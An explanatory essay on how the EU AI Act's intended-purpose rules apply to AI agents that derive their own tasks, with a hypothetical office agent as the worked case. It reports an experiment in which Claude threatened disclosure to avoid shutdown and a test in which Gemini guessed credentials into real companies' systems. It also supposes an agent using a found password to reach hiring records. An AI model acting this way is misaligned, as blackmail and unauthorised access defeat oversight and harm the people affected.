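# Intended-Purpose Regulation and AI Agents That Choose Their Own Tasks

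## What is an intended purpose, and what changes when an agent chooses its own tasks?

The intended purpose of a product is the use its maker declares for it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. In many branches of product law, that declaration determines which rules the product must meet. The same image software may be an ordinary consumer good if its maker offers it for sorting holiday pictures, but a medical device if the maker offers it for spotting skin cancer. The European Union took the idea from product safety law into its AI Act of 2024, as the journalist Luca Bertuzzi explains in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. AI agents, which plan and carry out work with little human approval, make the declaration harder to rely on because much of what they will do is settled only at runtime, while the system is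 operating.

A manufacturer is not completely free to decide what its product is for. The "Blue Guide", the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), bases intended use on either the information that the manufacturer or importer supplies or the ordinary use that follows from the product's design and construction. Labelling a kitchen knife as a paperweight would therefore not be enough to change its intended use.

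### Why regulators start from purpose

A maker declares a product's purpose before anyone uses it, so a regulator can act on that declaration before anyone is harmed. EU product law mostly works in this order. The maker assesses the product before selling it, and public authorities then check it against the declared purpose and the conditions of use that the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system's purpose helps determine whether it belongs in the high-risk class, which carries the AI Act's fullest set of duties, and is then used to judge whether the system meets those duties.

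Assessors also use the declaration to decide what to test. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator of medical devices, describes purpose as a "boundary condition" on the safety requirements for medical software. According to the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), the maker must show that the software is safe and effective for all the patients the maker names, and if the maker names no limits, the agency assumes the largest possible group.

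In an invented case in the guidance, a company declares that its software helps general practitioners to detect suspected gall bladder cancer from ultrasound images, in adults aged 18 to 70. Its evidence comes from a single centre of excellence, where specialists used one type of scanner on patients aged 43 to 79, more than 80% of them women. Nobody had tested the software with general practitioners. The company has to run a new study, narrow the declared age range to 45 to 75, and wait two years for authorisation. An assessor could find these gaps only because the company had said who would use the software and on which patients.

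The MHRA's rule of thumb is that a purpose is probably unsuitable if no trial could show that the product performs as the purpose claims. The agency has a similar concern about products that combine several unrelated medical functions, because no sensible trial could cover them all. A purpose such as "general productivity" would be hard to justify by this standard.

Intended purpose also divides responsibility. The Blue Guide in the Official Journal of the European Union gives the example of a professional machine tool designed for trained workers under an employer's supervision. If a distributor rents it to untrained consumers, the manufacturer is not responsible. But manufacturers must also plan for what an average user might reasonably do, and a footnote warns that professional tools may end up with amateurs, so the design and instructions must allow for this. The AI Act similarly recognises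 "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

All of this suits a product that does one job until somebody decides to change it. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which reports on a February 2026 workshop, says that a traditional device has a fairly narrow purpose that stays stable unless the manufacturer plans a discrete update, while an AI system may have abilities beyond those its maker has validated. It adds that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output of large language models, the text-producing systems inside most current agents. The report records a discussion and does not state agency policy, but the observation is hard to dispute.

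### What an AI agent does

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that people often use the term inconsistently. It finds broad agreement only that an agent, at a minimum, takes in information from its environment and acts on that information in ways that may affect the environment.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller description, in which an agent breaks a broad goal into smaller tasks and decides their order. It calls on outside tools such as databases, web browsers and mail programs, and carries out the intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes things outside itself, for instance by sending a message, altering a record or making a payment. It also evaluates the results and adjusts its plan, which may mean trying again,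 taking another route or passing the matter to a human. Nannini and colleagues regard calling outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

An agent is also distinct from the model inside it. One company may train a general-purpose model, a second may build an agent around it and market that agent, and a third may use the agent. The AI Act calls the second company the provider of the system and the third its deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the model's maker usually has the most technical expertise, while the provider and deployer are better placed to understand the setting in which the agent works.

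In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Anthropic told Claude to stock what employees would want, set prices, manage inventory and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to demand. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and once proposed delivering products in person. Anthropic repeated the trial some months later with better models and closer oversight, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

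These trials took place in 2025, and the mistakes reflect the models of that year more than agents in general, but the structure of the job is still relevant. Working from a short brief, the agents made weeks of purchases, pricing decisions and promises that nobody had listed in advance, while their declared purpose, running a small shop, stayed the same.

### Three ways in which the work can change

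When people say an agent is "changing its purpose," they may mean any of three events, which differ in who makes the choice and who can notice it.

A user may set a new task. In the example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its office assistant, but someone at a customer's company uses it to screen CVs anyway. A person has chosen the new use, and the law has long dealt with people using products in ways their makers did not intend. What's new is that repurposing an office assistant takes only one typed sentence. The company's management may never hear of it, whereas anyone in a workshop can see that a colleague has rebuilt a lathe for another job.

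In other cases the user's request stays the same, but the agent derives subtasks that nobody listed. *Mind The Gap* (2026) treats reliance on a static intended purpose as the AI Act's "foundational flaw", because agents generate new, unprogrammed paths to their objectives. That argument is too broad, since a new path is often not a new use. An agent that tries four search terms to find an invoice is still being used to find an invoice. The objection is strong when the path leads into an area with its own rules, or when the agent adopts means that the user would have refused.

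Gardhouse and colleagues describe an extreme instance from another Anthropic experiment. The researchers placed Claude in a simulated company, gave it access to internal email and told it to advance a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The researchers had assigned the goal, but no provider's list of intended uses would have included blackmail as a step towards it.

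The third possibility is that the agent gains new tools or enters a new field. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, describes a program that summarises documents until someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The connection and the request can happen separately. Connecting the records widens what the agent can reach even if nobody asks for a ranking, and once it has access, the agent might rank applicants as a step in some broader job without being asked.

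Providers also widen the reach of their own products. The MHRA uses the term "function creep" for updates that add features to medical software until its purpose becomes vague and the evidence no longer matches it. Occasionally an AI system extends its reach without a person making the connection. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, during a cybersecurity test, a Google Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing credentials.

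### Four facts that can trigger a duty

Every legal duty has a trigger, the fact that makes it apply. For agents, the trigger can be the declared purpose, the end use, the system's capability or the action it takes. These facts can first be checked at different times.

An authority can check a declared purpose before sale, largely from documents that record what the provider planned. An agent may depart from that plan the next day, even though the documents haven't changed.

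End use means what a particular recipient will do with an item, and export control relies partly on it. Under a catch-all control, an item that appears on no control list may still need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell it, that the item is going to a forbidden use or user. It makes sense to check at the time of the transaction, when the exporter can question the buyer and look for warning signs. But the use lies in the future, and often in another country, so the exporter has to judge a statement about it.

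Capability is what a system can do, regardless of who uses it or why. Developers can test for it before release, and they can estimate it earlier from a proxy such as the amount of computation used in training. Nannini and colleagues explain that the AI Act uses this proxy for general-purpose models, applying heavier duties to those whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as well as to those the Commission designates. Regulators can use capability to cover a powerful model that has no declared task, but they can't use it to determine which of the model's many abilities a given customer will use.

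Finally, an action is something the agent does to the world outside it, such as ranking a candidate or transferring a file. Someone can check an action only just before or as it happens. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates a registration phase, which covers an agent's documentation and integrity at deployment, from a phase of checks at every step while the agent runs. Human reviewers cannot do all these checks themselves. According to the paper, sending them every action would technically comply with the AI Act's human oversight rule but defeat its purpose. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and it needs a way to identify which actions matter.

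Providers can do part of this work before release. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's regulatory position depends on the field in which it operates, the type of external action it performs and whose rights the action affects. They advise providers to begin by listing everything the agent does to the outside world, including the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A provider can use this list to identify which laws to study, but the entries can be very coarse. For example, the single entry "sends email" covers both a lunch invitation and a medical opinion.

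A statute may combine several triggers. The AI Act, for example, classifies systems largely by declared purpose and singles out the most powerful models by capability. Triggers differ in how much the person checking can know. Before sale, there is still time to prevent harm, but the checker must partly guess how the system will be used. The use is much clearer when the agent acts, though there may be only seconds to intervene.

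### The office agent

An invented case combines these difficulties. A small manufacturer of machined metal parts in the European Union buys an office agent. On its website and in its instructions, the provider describes the agent as an assistant for "general productivity" and neither offers nor excludes uses in hiring, health or exports. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model. At installation, the manufacturer connects the agent to the firm's shared mailbox and file store and allows it to send replies without approval.

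The office manager tells the agent to clear a backlog of several weeks in the mailbox and gives no other instruction. The agent summarises the mail for her. It finds applications for a vacant job on the shop floor, compares them with the job advertisement and sends her a ranked list. An employee with diabetes has written to the shared address to ask how to adjust an insulin dose, and the agent replies with an answer. A foreign customer has asked for a machining drawing, and the agent finds it in the file store and sends it.

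Nobody gave the agent a new tool after it was installed. The employee set it a task by writing to the mailbox, perhaps without knowing that software would reply. The agent was ordered to clear the backlog, and it derived from that order both the ranking and the decision to send the drawing. The manager didn't approve any of the replies before they went out, and nobody at the company asked what the customer wanted the drawing for.

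## How does the EU AI Act classify an agent with no fixed task?

The AI Act has no separate class for agents. On its AI Act Service Desk, a public help site, the European Commission says that an agent will usually count as an AI system and typically contains a general-purpose model, so the existing rules for systems and models apply to it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". For now, the provider of the office agent has to classify it by its intended purpose, as with a credit-scoring program or an exam grader, but "general productivity" is so broad a purpose that it gives little guidance.

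The provider's duties depend largely on how the agent is classified. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have a process for managing its risks, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider of an agent that is not high-risk must still obey the Act's outright prohibitions, but otherwise mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

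### From a declared purpose to the high-risk class

Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use for which a system "is intended by the provider". This includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation, so a sales presentation can widen the purpose as much as a manual can. The definition does not mention what customers do with the system.

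Article 6 then sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) covers a system that is itself a product regulated under older product law, such as a medical device, or that is intended as a safety component of one, but only if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The office agent's reply about insulin raises the question of whether the agent is a medical device, which depends on how device regulators interpret a product's purpose.

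Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk by reference to Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system's purpose must include a use that the annex names, not just fall within one of these areas, and the list is closed unless the Commission amends it. For example, point 4(a), on recruitment and selection, names targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. A program that monitors a company's general reputation as an employer relates to recruitment but falls outside point 4(a) because it doesn't select anyone.

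For nearly all these uses, the annex covers systems "intended to be used" in the way described. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission equates this phrase with the intended purpose as the provider defines it. The provider has to classify the system before putting it on the market, so a tool sold for ranking applicants is high-risk even if nobody has ever run it. If a system's intended purpose doesn't include a listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Annex III.

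Adding a human reviewer doesn't affect how the system is classified, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with a high-risk classification, and the Commission does not accept it as a way to avoid that classification.

In April 2026, before the Commission published its draft, Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine types and matched each type's typical actions to the laws they trigger. The table below shows only what would make each type high-risk under the AI Act.

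| Type of agent | Typical actions | What makes it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | A role in credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | Its ordinary work |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Nothing listed |
| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, triggers payments | Assessing creditworthiness |
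| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, drafts messages | Nothing listed |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Feeding into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Monitors and repairs computer systems | Work on critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Status as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Drafts replies, sorts mail, books meetings | Nothing listed |

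An agent marked "Nothing listed" can still be regulated. Nearly all of these agents handle personal data, for example, and data protection law applies however the AI Act classifies them. The healthcare entry is too broad if it covers every agent in a clinic, since one that only books appointments may not be a medical device.

The table works well for an agent that a company sells for one of these jobs, but the office agent is harder to classify. Its provider sells something close to a personal assistant, but when the agent opened the job applications, it began doing the work of a recruitment agent with the same software and access as before.

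### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some systems with a purpose listed in Annex III do only minor work, and Article 6(3) allows their providers to take them out of the high-risk class. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
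- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The reasoning is that such systems don't materially influence a decision. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly, and a provider can't simply argue that its product is harmless in some other way.

In the draft's recruitment examples, software may check a lawyer's bar membership against an official register, organise CVs in a searchable database, schedule interviews or acknowledge applications without becoming high-risk. It may also write a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen. If the software chooses the required qualifications itself, the exemption no longer applies, because they affect who gets the job. The Commission also does not regard scoring or ranking material, or even labelling it "useful" or "less useful", as a narrow procedural task.

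A system whose purpose falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find departures from its past hiring patterns, a use that might ordinarily be exempt. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it profiles them and remains high-risk.

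Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, can reassess the system and order the provider to comply. They can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

A provider might also try to divide a sensitive task into pieces that look harmless. One agent could extract skills from CVs, another match them to the job advertisement, and a third sort the results. The Commission would treat the combination as a single system if its joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It expressly applies this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Procedural functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely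 separable and don't feed into the assessment of a particular case.

Paragraph 90 of the draft is less precise. It withholds the exemption from a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the combination must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, the paragraph would remove an interview scheduler's exemption merely because an agent operates it. It also refers readers to paragraph 72, on natural persons, when the reference should evidently be to paragraph 75, on linked systems. The narrower reading makes more sense, but the final text should state it.

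### How the Commission reads a broad description

Paragraphs 10 to 13 of the draft cover providers who describe their products in general terms. In paragraph 10, the European Commission distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, it asks providers to describe a system's functions and intended use unambiguously. If they intend the system for several contexts, they should describe those contexts so that an authority can see whether any is high-risk.

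Paragraph 12 contains the rule that matters most for agents. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful across many contexts and functions, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem the system's intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

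The Commission would consider contracts, terms of service and usage policies as well as the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation listed in Article 3(12). A provider can use these added documents to limit the purpose, but "merely asserting" an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or general presentation promote the excluded use. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials. Paragraph 13 makes the provider responsible for the assessment, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities.

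These paragraphs are not law. The draft states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, and this will also be true of the final version. But in the Skadden law firm's briefing *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the guidelines to influence how regulators classify systems. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, advises that a provider who departs from them will need a written justification.

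The Act required the Commission to issue the guidelines by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but the draft appeared only on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that it scheduled the final version for the end of the year. The final version had not appeared by late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Act's Advisory Forum was discussing agents as a possible subject for its future work. The May draft is therefore the latest version, and the Commission may still change it in response to the comments.

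### The office agent under three sets of documents

Two things that the office agent did could count as recruitment: summarising the job applications along with the other mail, and ranking the applicants.

Annex III does not list summarising ordinary mail, but summarising job applications comes closer to a listed use. The Commission suggests that software that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment category, and it treats purely descriptive analysis, such as sorting degrees into standard categories, as preparatory. A summary that listed every applicant's qualifications in the same format would probably be acceptable too. If the agent calls someone "a strong fit" or leaves out the weaker applicants, it is evaluating candidates. A prose summary can shift from describing to judging within one sentence, and the office manager did not say which she wanted.

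The ranking is easier to classify. The agent compared people with a job advertisement and ranked them, almost exactly as the matching tool in the Commission's first recruitment example does. Recruiters can override that tool's rankings, but it is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decision. None of the exemptions would apply to the office agent. A ranking is a specific evaluation, so it isn't preparatory, and the agent profiles the applicants by using their personal data to judge how well they suit the job.

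But on the Commission's reading, whether the agent is high-risk depends on what the provider wrote about it before the manufacturer bought it, so the ranking does not itself make the agent high-risk.

**The documents don't mention hiring.** In the original example, the provider offers an assistant for "general productivity" and excludes nothing. An agent that can read mail and open files can rank applicants, and the provider can easily foresee that some customers will receive job applications. Under paragraph 12, the agent's purpose therefore includes recruitment, which makes it high-risk from the day it goes on sale, even at a company that never hires anybody. The classification covers the whole agent, so the provider's duties also apply when the agent is doing other work, such as summarising delivery notes.

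It is less clear how many other listed uses the provider would have to consider. A mail assistant can't carry out remote face recognition, but it could assess an individual customer's creditworthiness or mark an apprentice's test. If the intended purpose includes every listed use that is feasible and foreseeable, the provider has to document and test the agent for each one. The MHRA has a similar concern about medical products that combine unrelated functions.

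**The provider excludes hiring only in the terms of service.** Its website still advertises help with any office task. The exclusion clearly fails if the website also shows the agent sorting CVs, because the provider is promoting the use it claims to forbid. The provider has a better argument if the website never mentions hiring. The sentence in paragraph 12 about mere assertions refers to providers whose presentation allows for or promotes the excluded use, and a general slogan arguably does neither. The provider would probably still lose, because the same paragraph requires consistent limits in all the materials. A customer who reads "any office task" on the website and never opens the terms has no reason to think hiring is excluded.

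If a provider's website, instructions, contract and technical documentation all state that customers must not use the agent to assess job applicants, and none of the examples suggests otherwise, recruitment is outside the intended purpose and can't make the agent high-risk. To keep the agent out of the high-risk category, the provider would need similar exclusions for the other listed uses that the agent could foreseeably perform.

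The agent might still produce the same ranking. Nannini and colleagues stress that the provider must assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, but this duty is in Article 9, which applies only to high-risk systems. A provider that successfully excludes hiring therefore also escapes the AI Act duty to consider what happens when customers ignore the exclusion. Responsibility may instead pass to the manufacturer under Article 25 if using the agent this way counts as changing its purpose.

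### Can a provider specify a use without mentioning it?

In paragraph 12, the Commission in effect treats a provider's failure to exclude a use as a declaration of that use. The obvious objection is that Article 3(12) refers to the use the provider has specified, and a provider whose documents never mention hiring can say it specified no such use.

Other parts of the draft support the objection. In paragraph 77, the Commission ties classification to the purpose "as defined by the provider". A footnote on recruitment says that software for evaluating tenders isn't high-risk just because it could theoretically evaluate a self-employed bidder. Foreseeability is also an awkward test for intended purpose, since the Act uses it to define misuse, meaning use outside that purpose.

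The structure of the Act raises another difficulty for paragraph 12. Article 25 covers people who change the purpose of a general-purpose system that was not previously high-risk, so the legislators must have expected such systems to exist. Under paragraph 12, the only such systems would be those whose providers had written careful exclusions. The Commission also describes Annex III as a limited list that keeps unnecessary burdens off most AI systems in the eight areas. Far fewer systems would avoid those burdens if every broadly marketed assistant were high-risk by default.

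The Commission has a good answer to the point about wording. A provider can specify a use by naming a broader category that includes it. A provider that advertises an agent for any office task has therefore made a claim about hiring, which is an office task. Foreseeability then helps establish how much the claim covers, and a use that the provider has offered is not misuse. The footnote on tenders is consistent with this, because a tool for evaluating tenders has a narrow declared purpose.

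If providers could avoid the high-risk class by staying silent, they would also have a reason to be vague. A company that openly sold its agent for ranking applicants would have to meet the full set of requirements, while a competitor with the same software and a vaguer website would have to meet almost none. The MHRA deals with a similar problem by assuming the largest possible patient group when a maker names no limits. Job applicants never see the provider's documents and have little power over how an employer assesses them, whereas the provider can avoid the presumption by stating clearly what its product is not for.

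On balance, the Commission's reading is convincing for agents that providers advertise as able to do almost anything. It is less convincing when the description just lacks detail, as when a small developer releases an agent with two lines of documentation. Paragraph 12 allows for this distinction because it applies to systems that a provider *presents* as broadly applicable. A court could accept the rule for the office agent and still refuse to infer a high-risk purpose from documentation that makes no broad claim.

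Gardhouse and colleagues call it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by describing a use outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent. They welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", and it does clarify which descriptions will work, but it is less clear about actual use. Paragraphs 77 and 78 make actual use irrelevant to classification, yet under the footnote on tenders, using the software must not result in a de facto selection of self-employed people. If a provider's documents were perfect but thousands of its customers used the agent to rank applicants, an authority could find some support in that footnote for looking beyond the documents. The question will stay open until the Court of Justice decides it.

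According to Nannini and colleagues, a business that sells a platform for all kinds of agents faces a choice, because it can't know at the design stage what its customers will do. It can restrict the platform's intended purpose, by contract and by technical means, or build for the strictest rules it can foresee applying. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may later subject the business to the duties of a high-risk provider. Paragraph 12 makes this choice more urgent, because a broadly advertised platform would be high-risk from its first sale, before any customer had used it for anything sensitive.

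More providers will probably choose restriction. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider of a general agent therefore has a strong reason to exclude the listed uses, and perhaps to sell a separate product tested for hiring. This would give customers and regulators more accurate documents, but it would help applicants less if the general agent still ranked them whenever their CVs arrived in the mailbox.

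### When the rules apply

The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed these dates to **2 December 2027** and **2 August 2028**. Gardhouse and colleagues record that the European Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, on 29 June.

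One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. If a provider follows these standards, its system is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

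If the office agent ranked job applicants today, neither its provider nor the manufacturer would yet have any high-risk duties under the AI Act. But the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents intended to interact with people. The employee who asked about insulin should therefore have been able to tell that the reply came from software, regardless of how the provider had described the agent's purpose.

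## Who is responsible under EU law when an agent's use changes after release?

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, but under Article 25 those duties pass to anyone else who changes the system or its use in certain ways. For the office agent, this matters most when the provider has excluded hiring in all its documents and the agent ranks job applicants anyway. The provider then has no high-risk duties, so either the manufacturer has taken them on or nobody has.

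### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, any of them becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- making a substantial modification to such a system, if the system remains high-risk
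- modifying the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. A staffing firm that puts its own name on another company's CV-screening system becomes the provider even if it does not change the software, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract.

An AI system's purpose can change without any technical work on the system itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general-purpose system a purpose listed in Annex III.

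The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Digital Omnibus amended Article 25(2), this help expressly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

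The exclusion that keeps the office agent's provider out of the high-risk rules would therefore also free the provider from helping the manufacturer. The manufacturer, which makes metal parts, would have to document, test and assess an agent whose design it has never seen. In practice, it would probably have to stop using the agent on applicants.

Schnurr points to a possible way around this in Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. That paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. It is unclear whether an original provider that escapes the duty to help as a former provider could still owe the same help as a supplier.

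### Misuse or a new purpose?

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a customer can't change the provider's specification. Yet Article 25(1)(c) makes sense only if a customer can set its own purpose for the system. But the Act also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined in Article 3(13), for what customers do when they ignore the provider's specification.

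An employee who ranks job applicants with an assistant whose provider forbids that use seems to fit the descriptions of both misuse and a new purpose. The employer remains a deployer if the ranking is only misuse, but becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it amounts to a new purpose.

The Act doesn't say where misuse ends and a new purpose begins. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. The human resources staff still rank candidates themselves, but use it to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may prefer a high threshold. His concern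 is still reasonable, since a full conformity assessment is a lot to require for an occasional comparison of candidates.

One workable test would be whether the company has settled on the use. A prepared prompt, a written procedure or a regular habit suggests that it has, while a single request from one employee looks more like misuse. This test would keep deployers from becoming providers by accident, but it would do little to protect applicants in the first ranking, who can lose a job as easily as those ranked later.

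### Three versions of the applicant ranking

Suppose the office agent's provider has consistently excluded hiring from its intended uses. Otherwise, the Commission's draft rule on broad descriptions would already make the provider responsible for a high-risk system, so Article 25(1)(c) would not apply.

In the simplest version, the office manager orders the agent to rank the applicants. She chose this use at work, with a system that the manufacturer controls, so if anyone modified the purpose, it was the manufacturer, acting through her. The only doubt is whether one order is enough. The manufacturer has plainly adopted a new purpose if she gives the same order for every vacancy, but a single order against company policy is better described as misuse. Schnurr asks for guidance on this kind of gradual change, in which employees bring a system into a high-risk area through everyday use, without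 a decision by management.

Now suppose the manager connects the hiring database so that the agent can schedule interviews, and the agent starts ranking the candidates without being asked. She connected the database deliberately, but she didn't choose the ranking. If her intention is what counts, she did not make the agent high-risk, because she gave it a scheduling task, which the Commission's draft treats as minor.

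Article 25(1)(c) applies only when someone *modifies* a purpose, and a person can make a use possible without adopting it. The opposing argument is that anyone who connects hiring records to an agent that sorts and prioritises things should expect it to rank people. The Commission reasons similarly about providers that advertise their products broadly. But the Act uses foreseeability to define misuse, so an unintended but foreseeable ranking fits better under misuse than under Article 25(1)(c).

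The answer could change if the manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, because the manufacturer would then arguably have adopted the new purpose. Her choice would be the human decision that the rule requires, but it would come only after the agent had assessed the applicants.

In the last version, the agent finds the database itself. While clearing the mailbox, it comes across a password in the shared files, opens the hiring records and ranks the candidates. Nobody asked for a ranking or connected the agent to the database. The manager told it to clear the mailbox, the manufacturer left a password where it could read it, and the provider built it to look for useful information. All of them contributed, but none modified the agent's intended purpose. The agent can't be the "other third-party" in Article 25 either, because it is software and cannot take on a provider's legal duties.

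Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to a system whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The manager might still adopt the ranking by using it. But if the agent rejects the weaker applicants by email as part of clearing the mailbox, nobody makes a decision before the applicants are affected. Under the Act's wording, the agent is still not high-risk, and nobody has the duties of a high-risk provider.

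The definition of misuse fits this version better because it includes uses that may result from interaction with other systems as well as from human behaviour. But a gap remains, because only providers of high-risk systems have to plan for misuse under Article 9. There is a good case for holding the original provider responsible, since only it can change how the agent behaves for every customer. However, Article 25(1) concerns other parties, and the provider's stated purpose hasn't changed.

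Even when the duties clearly pass to a customer, the original provider may never find out. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the new provider to notify the original one, and it is unclear whether the original provider must look for such changes. New providers of high-risk systems must register those systems in an EU database, but a customer that doesn't know it has become a provider is unlikely to do so.

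*Article 96*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification. In its May draft on classification, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain in detail when each of the three routes applies. These had still not been published in June, when Schnurr set out the questions he wanted them to answer.

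### Unpredictable steps and foreseeable uses

Because the same instructions can lead an agent to take different steps each time, *Mind The Gap* infers that all intermediate actions are "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". This argument would excuse the provider in all three versions.

Nannini and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With ten tools and six steps, that is up to a million paths, more than any provider could test.

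A use can be reasonably foreseeable under the Act even if the agent's individual steps are not, because many different sequences of steps may lead to only a few kinds of use. The office agent's provider can know that companies receive job applications by email and that an agent told to deal with them may sort them by merit. It can know this without knowing whether the agent will open the invoices or the applications first, or how it will search for a missing CV.

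*Mind The Gap* contains an argument against its own claim. In discussing the British data protection regulator, it says an agent's purpose is "strictly bound" by its standing instructions and the tools it can use. If an agent reads too much personal data, the paper blames the developer for failing to restrict the agent's access. But a developer who can choose suitable restrictions must be able to foresee at least the kinds of action those restrictions are meant to prevent.

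The claim is more persuasive for combinations of tools or tactics that nobody has seen before. Few providers would have listed blackmail as a risk of an email assistant before Anthropic's experiment, but they have less excuse now, because each published incident adds to what a provider can reasonably foresee. A Gemini model has already guessed its way into real companies' systems during a test, so even the version in which the office agent opens the hiring database by itself is hard to call unforeseeable.

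Foreseeability still has limits as a basis for responsibility. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life, which suits agents whose failures appear only in use. But the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. They say this arguably excludes harms from emergent behaviour that providers did not anticipate.

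### Changes to an agent that is already high-risk

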